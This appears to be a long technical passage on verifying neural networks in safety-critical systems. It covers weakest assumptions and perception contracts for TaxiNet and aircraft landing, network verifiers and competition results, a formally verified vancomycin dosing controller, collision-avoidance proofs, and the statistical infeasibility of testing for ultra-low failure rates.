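Most systems are more complicated than the car, and engineers may not be able to guess the right condition. A program can compute it if the system is modelled with a finite number of states. The standard example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps a plane on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer the plane in a closed loop.

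The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models the controller and the plane's movement, leaves out the camera and the network, and lets the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. A program then computes the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on the omitted part that still keeps the rest of the system safe.

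Let M be the model of the rest of the system and P the safety property. An assumption A is the weakest if, for every component N, M combined with N satisfies P exactly when N satisfies A. The networks that satisfy A are therefore exactly the ones that are safe in this system. Any other network can put the plane in danger, and a stricter condition than A would reject some safe networks.

To get a finite model, Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into three zones: the middle, up to 2.7 metres on either side of the line, and a zone to the left and right of it. They also divide the plane's heading into left, roughly straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight. They first check that the system is safe with perfect estimates, because otherwise the fault lies in the controller. The computation, which adapts a 2002 algorithm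 for ordinary software, then has five steps:

1. Add an error state, which the plane enters if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Hide everything except the information that passes between the network and the rest of the system.
2. Work backwards from the error. The command and the plane's movement follow automatically from the estimate, so treat the estimate that led to them as the error.
3. Merge all states that the same sequence of visible events could lead to. If one of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
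4. Allow every sequence that can never occur in the model, since there is no reason to forbid it.
5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute one version with both the true positions and the estimates visible, and another with only the estimates. The second is more practical, because in use the system has no access to the true position. It has only 7 states, while the model of the controller and the plane has 99. The 7 states correspond to the positions and headings that the plane can reach:

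| True zone and heading | Commands that are safe |
| --- | --- |
| Middle, straight | Any |
| Middle, pointing left | Straight or right |
| Middle, pointing right | Straight or left |
| Left, straight | Straight or right |
| Left, pointing left | Right |
| Right, straight | Straight or left |
| Right, pointing right | Left |

The version without true positions works so well because every command in the model has exactly one result. The plane starts in the middle and each estimate triggers a known command, so the sequence of estimates is enough to calculate where the plane is, even if every estimate is wrong. A real plane may skid or turn more slowly than the model predicts, and the calculated position would then drift from the real one. If the model included such effects, the condition on the estimates would have to be stricter. In some systems, no condition on the estimates alone is enough.

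#### What the requirement looks like for one image

The weakest assumption applies to sequences of estimates, but many test sets consist of unrelated images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derive *local specifications*, each of which gives the acceptable estimates for one true position and heading. If the network satisfies all of them, it also satisfies the weakest assumption.

One local specification covers a plane that is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.7 degrees to the right. It allows an estimate with the correct zone and heading, one with the middle zone and the correct heading, or one with the correct zone and a straight heading. The controller turns left in all three cases, which is the only safe command.

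This differs a lot from an ordinary accuracy score. Suppose the plane is 2.8 metres to the right and points 12 degrees to the right:

- Network 1 estimates 2.6 metres and 11 degrees. It is off by only 0.2 metres and 1 degree, but the controller goes straight on, and in the model the plane leaves the taxiway.
- Network 2 estimates 0 metres and 30 degrees. It is off by 2.8 metres and 18 degrees, but the controller turns left and the plane is safe.

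The coarse zones partly account for this example. A real plane 2.8 metres from the line has over 5 metres to spare, but the model treats it like one 7.9 metres away. Smaller zones make the requirement more realistic but the computation larger. With 101 zones across the taxiway, the model of the controller and the plane has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The program took 82 seconds on a laptop. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the local specifications to help write requirements for the network.

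#### Stopping the plane when the assumption fails

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption for every picture its camera might take. A monitor can instead check each estimate against the assumption as it arrives, and stop the system at the first one that violates it. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested this in a probabilistic model, using 11,108 images to estimate how often the network makes each kind of mistake. With the monitor, the plane in the model never broke either safety limit.

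However, the chance that the monitor stops the plane approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. This happens with any steady error rate. If each step had a 1% chance of a forbidden estimate, the monitor would stop 63% of runs within 100 steps and over 99% within 500.

The error rates in their published model are much higher than that in some positions. When the plane points to the right, the network identifies the heading zone correctly only 52% of the time. If the plane is also in the right-hand zone, these rates imply that about 26% of estimates are unsafe. The monitor makes the system safe, but it may stop the plane before it gets very far. Stopping is also safe only in some situations, since a plane can usually stop on a taxiway but not in the air.

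Researchers still use the taxiing problem. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the zones with continuous movement at 5 metres per second and steering that varies smoothly with the estimates. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates TaxiNet's error rates separately for bright and dark images.

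### From data: perception contracts

The weakest assumption takes no account of what the actual network can do. It may demand more than any network achieves, and it contains nothing about the light or weather in which a particular network works. A *perception contract* starts from measurements of the actual network. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives, for each true state x of the system, a set M(x) of possible estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

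- **Conformance:** whenever the true state is x, the network's estimate lies in M(x), in every environment that the contract covers.
- **Correctness:** the system is safe even if the estimate can be anything in M(x).

These conditions are in tension. A very small M(x) makes the safety proof easy but leaves out estimates that the real network gives, and making M(x) very large to be sure of including them leaves almost nothing about the system provable. For TaxiNet, M(x) has to contain every estimate that the network actually gives in state x, and only estimates that the local specification for x allows.

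Li and colleagues try to find such a set automatically. Their program samples true states and environments, runs the network on the resulting images and fits a centre and a radius for M(x). It then calculates every path the system could take if the estimates were anywhere in M(x). If some of these paths are unsafe, the program divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes environments in which the network performs poorly, and tries again. It returns either a range of environments in which the system is safe or a set of starting positions and environments in which the system fails.

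Li and colleagues applied this to an automated landing system they had developed with industrial partners. The plane approaches from 2.3 kilometres away and 120 metres up. A network finds key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the plane's position and orientation. The plane has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the landing. They varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun.

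After 12 rounds, the program had found a set of safe lighting conditions with a complicated shape. The network mostly did badly in very dim or very bright surroundings. It also failed near normal brightness at certain sun angles, because glare hid the key points, but it worked well at the same angles in dimmer surroundings. A developer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could easily have missed this. In simulation, all 30 landings inside the safe set succeeded, and 8 of 10 outside it failed.

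The safety proof, however, requires the network's estimates to lie in M(x) every time, and Li and colleagues aimed for only 90% of the time. To be 99.9% confident of that rate, with a margin of 1 percentage point, they needed about ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. This formula applies only to a contract chosen before looking at the samples. The program fitted the contract to the same samples it used to measure conformance, so the true confidence is lower.

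Conformance was better in the 30 simulated landings, where 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates satisfied the contract. About 14 estimates per landing still violated it, and the proof does not cover a landing with even one violation. All 30 landings succeeded anyway, presumably because one bad estimate seldom matters. These simulations are only limited evidence that the system lands safely. If one landing in ten failed, 30 successes in a row would still occur about 4% of the time.

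Li and colleagues also studied a racing drone that flies through a series of gates in fog and poor light. Its vision system was so sensitive that they lowered the conformance target to 70%. All 20 simulated flights in conditions the program had approved were safe, while 19 of 20 flights in other conditions failed. The method seems good at finding the conditions in which a system works, even where its formal guarantee is weak.

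Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds only if states and environments occur about as often in use as they did in the samples. If planes start landing at an airport with different runway markings, the contract may no longer apply.

#### Using the contract in reverse

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses perception contracts to correct a network's output while the car is driving. A perception contract gives the possible estimates for each true state, but a moving car has only the estimate, so the method inverts the contract to find all the true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were true. For example, if the estimated distance to the car ahead is 20 metres and the true distance could be anywhere from 14 to 26, the controller acts as if it were 14.

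The tests used simulated cruise control with three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, for 54 scenarios in total. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two widely used vision networks, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the driving time on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes not among the states that the inverted contract allowed, so the correction guarded against the wrong danger.

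Part of the reason is that Miao and colleagues trained a second neural network to produce the inverse, using about 5,000 examples, instead of calculating it from a contract. On new data, the second network's output contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Their safety proof requires 100%, so it depends on a second black box that doesn't fully meet its own contract.

### Choosing between the methods

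| | Derivation by hand | Weakest assumption | Perception contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it needs | Simple equations, and an engineer who can find the right condition | A finite model of the system without the network | A model of the system's movement, the finished network, and many images with known true states |
| What it produces | A condition on the network's inputs and outputs | All sequences of estimates that keep the system safe | The conditions in which this particular network is safe |
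| When it is available | Before training | Before training | After training |
| Where it breaks | The system is too complicated for algebra | The model is too large, or its zones too coarse | The network sometimes leaves the contract, or conditions change |

The first two methods suit a developer who has yet to train or buy a network, because they produce a requirement that any candidate has to meet. A perception contract is more useful when the developer already has a network and needs to know where it can be used. A project could well compute the weakest assumption first and later use a perception contract to find the weather and light in which the finished network meets that assumption.

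All three depend on a correct model of the rest of the system.

### The difficulty of specifying "sees a pedestrian"

The car's network receives two distances, so a verifier can directly check the condition "for every reading between −3.25 and 3.25". TaxiNet's local specifications begin with a condition such as "if the plane is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line". But TaxiNet receives pixels, not this distance, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a plane in that position.

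*Vehicle*, by Daggitt and colleagues, uses the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect the two kinds of statement. Engineers think in metres and degrees, but a network takes in scaled numbers without units. The translation is easy for the car because the software adds 4 to each reading and divides the result by 8, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. A program can translate the whole contract in the same way.

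A requirement to detect pedestrians can't be stated exactly in terms of the network's input. A colour image of 1280 × 720 pixels consists of about 2.8 million numbers, and an exact requirement would need a condition on these numbers that holds for all images with a pedestrian and for no others. Developers train a network because they can't write down such a condition.

The neighbouring components still determine part of the requirement. For example, a car that drives at 50 km/h, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop, so the network has to detect anyone in its path from at least that far away. As with the "No Entry" sign, engineers can work out how many images the network gets and how many it is allowed to miss. But the brakes and the controller don't determine which images contain a pedestrian.

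Developers usually describe the images in words instead. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) studies a braking system of this kind, in which a learned detector feeds an ordinary braking program. Differences in a pedestrian's size or clothing, the light or the weather can make the system fail even if the braking program works perfectly. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes giving every performance requirement its own operating range, including how far the camera may have deteriorated. Testers can then collect images for each condition, but they still can't prove anything about all the images that fit a description such as "light rain".

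A developer can be more exact with a simulator, because it generates each image from a known scene. They can then define "images with a pedestrian within 19 metres" as whatever the simulator draws for such scenes. This requirement is precise, but it covers only simulated pedestrians, so someone has to show that real ones look similar enough. Another approach, which Pai mentions, uses human vision as the standard. If people can still recognise an object after a change to the image, such as added blur, the network has to recognise it too.

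With real images, the people who label them ultimately define "pedestrian". They decide whether to count a reflection in a shop window, a life-size figure on a poster, or someone whose legs are hidden by a parked car. The contract then covers whatever they counted as a pedestrian. If they left out people in wheelchairs, a network could get every test image right and still fail to detect someone in a wheelchair on the road.

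## Proving that the network keeps its contract

Once engineers have an exact condition on a network's inputs and outputs, such as the one for the car in a crosswind, they can try to prove that the network satisfies it. Testing can't prove this, because the network could still violate the condition between two tested values. Even testing every combination of 100 values for each of five inputs would take 10 billion runs. A network verifier works with whole ranges of inputs instead.

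### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It returns either a counterexample (an input in the set whose output breaks the condition) or a proof that none exists, unless it reaches the time limit first.

The simplest way to find a proof is to pass intervals through the network one layer at a time. In the networks that verifiers handle best, each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two such neurons and an output y:

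- h1 = max(0, 2x)
- h2 = max(0, 2x − 1)
- y = h1 − h2

Suppose the contract requires y to be at most 1.25. Since 2x lies between 0 and 2, so does h1. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h2 lies between 0 and 1. The largest y that these intervals allow is 2 − 0 = 2, so they don't prove the contract.

However, the network does keep its contract, because y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 1. The bound is loose because the intervals don't capture that both neurons receive the same x. The values h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 can't occur together, since the first requires x to be 1 and the second requires x to be at most 0.5.

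Splitting the input range makes the bound tighter:

| Range of x | h1 | h2 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 1 to 1.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 |

One split is enough to prove the contract for the lower half of the range. The upper half needs two more rounds of splitting, after which each of its four pieces has an upper bound of 1.25. The full proof therefore uses five pieces. But interval bounds could never prove that y is at most 1, because a piece of width w in the upper half always has an upper bound of 1 + 2w.

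Most modern verifiers keep formulas in x as well as intervals. Here, h1 is 2x, and h2 is never less than 2x − 1, because max(0, z) is never less than z. So y is at most 2x − (2x − 1) = 1 over the whole range, without splitting. In larger networks, such formulas are only approximations, and the verifier still has to split.

Splitting the inputs soon takes a lot of computation. Cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 pieces, and an image has thousands of inputs. For larger networks, verifiers usually split on neurons instead. They treat z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases because the neuron follows a simple formula in each. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but a good verifier can rule out most of them in large groups.

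The annual competition for network verifiers shows how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds from formulas without splitting. On one set of small aircraft networks, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while five tools that also split proved all 139.

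### A controller for an antibiotic

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) works out the drug-dosing example for vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys, which happened to 31.7% of patients in a clinical study the paper cites.

Their network has five inputs, two layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and one output, the next dose. They trained it on simulated treatments of 50 patients, in which a simple rule set a dose every 12 hours for 24 days. They only wanted to show that a network can meet the safety condition, so they did not evaluate how well theirs treats patients.

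The safety property is that the concentration of vancomycin in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe, at any time or after any number of doses. The property assumes that the concentration starts at or below the limit and that each dose has time to reach its peak before the next one. A verifier can't check the property directly, because it has no model of time or the body. Most verifiers also accept only linear conditions, which can multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable.

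In the model, a dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

C(D, t) = D × ka / (V × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke × t) − e^(−ka × t))

where ka and ke are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which it spreads. Sirman and colleagues reduce the safety property to a linear condition in three steps:

1. Look at one dose. If the concentration is c and the network prescribes f(c), require c + C(f(c), t) ≤ C_safe at every later time t. Induction over the doses then covers the whole treatment.
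2. Replace "every later time" with the time of the peak, which is ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke) hours after the dose.
3. Put in the patient's values for ka, ke and V. Everything in the formula except the dose is now a constant, K, and the condition becomes c + K × f(c) ≤ C_safe.

For example, suppose ka is 1 per hour, ke is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. A dose then peaks after about 2.6 hours, and K is about 0.0155 per litre. If the limit is 30 mg per litre and the current concentration is 22, the network may prescribe at most 8 / 0.0155, or about 516 mg.

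#### Joining the two proofs

The verifier Marabou checks the linear condition for every patient in the specified ranges: ages 18 to 89, weights 50 to 100 kg, temperatures 36.5 to 40 °C, white blood cell counts 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, and concentrations from zero to the limit. The proof assistant Rocq handles the exponential curve, the peak and the induction.

Both programs work from a single specification written in a language called Vehicle, where engineers can use ordinary units such as degrees and kilograms. Vehicle translates the specification into queries for Marabou and into definitions and assumptions for Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues have extended Vehicle to three other proof assistants, and it can also turn a specification into a training objective for the network. Sharing one specification prevents the verifier from proving one condition while the system proof relies on a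 slightly different one, which is an easy mistake to make by hand.

Even the difference between "at most" and "less than" can cause such a mismatch. To prove that the concentration is at most the limit, a verifier searches for a case where it is strictly greater, and Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore require the concentration to stay strictly below the limit. But this condition would fail for a patient already at the limit, even with a dose of zero. So they apply it only when the patient's current concentration is up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they require the dose to be smaller than a tiny amount that counts as zero. The device has to round such doses down to zero, because the network's output is always at least slightly positive.

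#### What the model leaves out

The patient ranges fit people who are ill better than people who are recovering. A healthy adult often has fewer than 7,500 white blood cells per microlitre, so successful treatment can move a patient outside the ranges the proof covers.

The condition also has to treat the volume V as a constant, even though V depends on a patient's size, because the condition would not be linear if V changed with weight. If V were 25 litres instead of 50 for a small patient, the 516 mg dose would raise the concentration by 16 mg per litre, to 38. Someone therefore has to rerun Marabou with each patient's own values or choose values cautious enough for everyone.

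The model treats the body as one well-mixed compartment. More accurate models of vancomycin have several, since the drug takes time to move between the blood and other tissues. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. If the whole 516 mg entered the blood at once, it would add 10.3 mg per litre instead of 8, pushing the concentration over the limit.

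The theorem that Rocq checked also leaves out any vancomycin that was in the blood at the start, because it adds up only the concentrations from the doses that the network prescribes. The same reasoning would probably cover the initial concentration, as long as it is already falling.

### How large a network can be

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026, the competition grew to 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN won that year, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using an AI coding agent, came second.

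The table shows some of the winner's results. The number of parameters is the number of adjustable values in a network.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft turn advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
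| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network is over a thousand times bigger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. Transformers, which are also the basis of large language models, multiply variables together and contain other operations that are hard to bound. These vision transformers are simplified as well as small, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

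Another tool, ACT, returned a proof for all 200 transformer problems, but it came tenth overall and gave wrong answers on other problems. The people who proposed the transformer problems warn that the set may not expose mistaken proofs.

No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, so most of the properties are false. The neurons in these networks also jump between −1 and 1, which probably makes them harder to bound.

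The image properties are also much narrower than the contract for the dosing network. A typical one requires the network to give the same answer for a single photograph and every image whose pixels all differ from it by less than a small amount. A proof about a network with 138 million parameters may therefore cover only one photograph and images almost identical to it.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Ladner and colleagues describe several of the best networks trained for easier verification on this set. The most accurate gets about 85% right, but α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and stable under tiny changes for only 60%.

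### Splitting a network into parts

A verifier checking a large network can run out of memory long before it finishes. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the network into consecutive parts. The paper's program, CoVeNN, works out an assumption about the values passed from one part to the next, and an existing verifier checks each part separately.

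As with separate components, the earlier layers have to make this assumption, A, true, and the later layers rely on it. Finding a good A is difficult. In the two-neuron example, the first part would be the two neurons and the second part the subtraction. The assumption "h1 is between 0 and 2, and h2 is between 0 and 1" is true but too weak, because it allows an output of 2. If A also includes "h1 is at most h2 + 1", the output can't exceed 1. CoVeNN similarly improves its assumptions step by step until they are accurate enough for the proof, and this doesn't require anyone to know what the numbers between the layers mean.

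Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 properties of 7 networks, and it verified nearly seven times as many as the best existing verifiers. Those verifiers can't have verified many more than 20, so the problems were hard. CoVeNN makes memory less of an obstacle, but network size is still a limit.

### Proved networks that still allow collisions

The aircraft networks in the competition come from research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers proposed 45 small networks to replace its large lookup table. Each network has 300 neurons and maps five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft to one of five advisories, such as a sharp left turn or "clear of conflict".

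The field's standard test consists of ten properties of these networks. One forbids "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The first attempts to verify the properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, taking less than two minutes for each. In 47 of these combinations, the network violates the property.

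Even if all 186 properties were true, the aircraft could still collide, because each property covers only a single decision. Avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, and each one changes the aircraft's position before the next. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an instant response to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight ahead, and still found collisions.

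Many programs for such closed-loop analysis calculate the set of states the system could reach after each step. They have to approximate these sets, and the errors add up, so their guarantees often cover only seconds of operation. Researchers continue to improve these programs. *ARCH26*, the report on a 2026 competition for them, covers four programs and 12 problems.

#### A guarantee without a time limit

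In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to avoid the time limit. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous movement. Their method has four steps:

1. Write down a *control envelope*, which gives the actions that are allowed in each situation. In cruise control, full braking is always allowed, and other actions are allowed only if the gap is large enough.
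2. Prove in differential dynamic logic that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever.
3. Convert the envelope automatically into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs.
4. Use a network verifier to check that condition.

This is the two-part argument again, with "always chooses an allowed action" as the network property ψ. The condition that makes an action allowed is usually nonlinear. For example, braking distance grows with the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the condition with linear pieces, then check exactly whether each apparent counterexample is real.

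They tested the method on a related set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Even with an intruder in level flight, the networks were safe for only two of the eight possible previous advisories. For the other six, the program found over 100,000 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, a network advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then a descent at the same rate, and the near collision follows six seconds later.

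Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well in simulation but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range, because the dangerous gusts were rare.

Earlier studies had proved the climb-and-descend networks safe in some special cases and found unsafe advisories in others. The 2024 work mapped all the unsafe inputs for an intruder in level flight. Daggitt and colleagues point out that people still had to join the network proof and the system proof by hand. Vehicle's shared specification, which the vancomycin study uses, was the next step.

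### What a proof still leaves open

A proof can be wrong because the verifier has a bug. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main track. The winner had one such failure, and NeuralSAT, the project that CoVeNN belongs to, had 94. These counts don't distinguish false alarms from false proofs, and only a false proof could make someone trust an unsafe network. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

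#### Input scaling

Networks usually receive scaled inputs. The vancomycin network's software subtracts an average from each input and divides the result by a standard deviation, and the Vehicle specification includes both values. The proof holds only if the device uses the same values.

Suppose the average concentration in the specification is 15 and the standard deviation is 5, but someone installs software that uses an average of 20. The software converts a patient's concentration of 22 to (22 − 20) / 5 = 0.4, which the network treats as a concentration of 17. The network may then prescribe a dose that adds 13. This dose is consistent with what Marabou proved, because 17 + 13 does not exceed the limit of 30, but it would raise the patient's actual concentration to 35.

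#### Rounding

Many verifiers model networks with exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two devices running the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs if they add the same terms in a different order.

This caused trouble in the competition, where an input very close to the limit could be a counterexample on one computer and not on another. The organisers now run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the condition only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. An engineer can guard against rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter condition than the system needs. Some tools, such as PyRAT, also account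 for rounding in the proof itself.

#### The camera

A proof about a network that receives camera images covers some set of images, and the right set is hard to choose. Verifiers work well with sets in which each pixel can change a little. But when a camera turns slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white road marking can change from black to white. A limit on pixel changes loose enough to allow this would allow almost any image.

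One set of problems in the competition uses images taken from slightly different camera positions. Tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the positions differ by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) start from the movement of objects instead. They divide a picture into its objects and calculate limits on how each pixel can change as an object turns or shifts, for example when a robot arm's angle is anywhere from 40 to 45 degrees. A verifier can then use these limits. They tested the method on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where, unlike on a street, the program has an exact description of how every object looks.

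Other researchers replace the camera with a second neural network that generates an image from a position. For one aircraft-taxiing controller, this reduces the verifier's input to four numbers: the plane's position, its heading and two values for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 verification problems for this controller. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

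#### The physical world

The system proof also depends heavily on its model of the world, as the vancomycin and collision-avoidance examples both show. Teuber and colleagues proved two collision-avoidance cases safe only for an intruder in level flight. When they let the intruder climb or descend, they found unsafe advisories in both cases.

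## Measuring the network when proof is out of reach

When engineers cannot produce a proof, as with TaxiNet's camera images, they can collect many images, count the network's mistakes and estimate how often it will fail. This gives a guarantee with a stated probability, like the one on the example label.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of its inputs. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable coincidence. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which the chance of a clean record is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

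(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This bound is 0.1%, the figure on the label, after 3,000 tests and one in a million after 3 million.

Even the second figure allows a large error about every 28 hours if the network processes ten images a second. Establishing that figure would also take a million hours of driving if each of the 3 million images had to come from a different 20-minute drive. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night for more than a year.

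Higher confidence requires more tests, and so does allowing for a failure. The bound is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence with no failures, and about 4.7/n at 95% confidence with one failure. In the second case, the developer needs about 4,700 tests to claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The developer should choose the number of tests beforehand. Someone who plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 4,700 has had two chances to pass, so the real confidence is about 92%.

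"95% confidence" means that a network with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the network is good enough. If a developer tests 20 networks that each have a failure rate of 0.1%, each on its own 3,000 images, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who picks the best of many candidates therefore needs fresh images to test the winner.

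### Conditions for using the bound

In the example label, each of the 3,000 images comes from a different drive to keep the tests independent. If the developer took 100 images from each of 30 drives instead, and the network's failures depended mostly on conditions that last a whole drive, such as the weather, the images would provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests. If the network passed every test, the developer could then conclude only that it fails on no more than about 10% of drives.

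The tests also have to resemble actual use, with each condition appearing about as often as it will in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Unusually difficult images are good for finding faults, but developers can't use them to estimate the failure rate in service unless they also know how common each kind of difficulty is.

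Finally, the bound applies to one fixed version. If the developer corrects the network after a failure, the count restarts from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can rule this out.

All of this assumes that the network behaves the same way in testing as in use, and that the testers can recognise a wrong answer. If labellers get one test image in 10,000 wrong, the testers can hardly measure a failure rate of one in a million.

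### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation authorities often require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This isn't excessive, because Littlewood and Strigini estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

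In 1993, two NASA researchers published a detailed argument that no statistical method could get around this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a 10-hour flight. They calculate how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

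| Copies on test | Average wait |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

One possible shortcut is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 corrections, but the last of these bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

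Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. In their analysis, someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it lasts a million more is about one in 1,000. To finish the test believing that the program will probably last a million hours, an engineer must have believed it almost as firmly at the start.

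#### Where a strong prior belief could come from

A developer's track record provides some evidence, but less than one might expect. If a method has produced a good enough system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes out of ten. The estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the earlier systems really were good enough, which is hard to know if the requirement is too strict to test.

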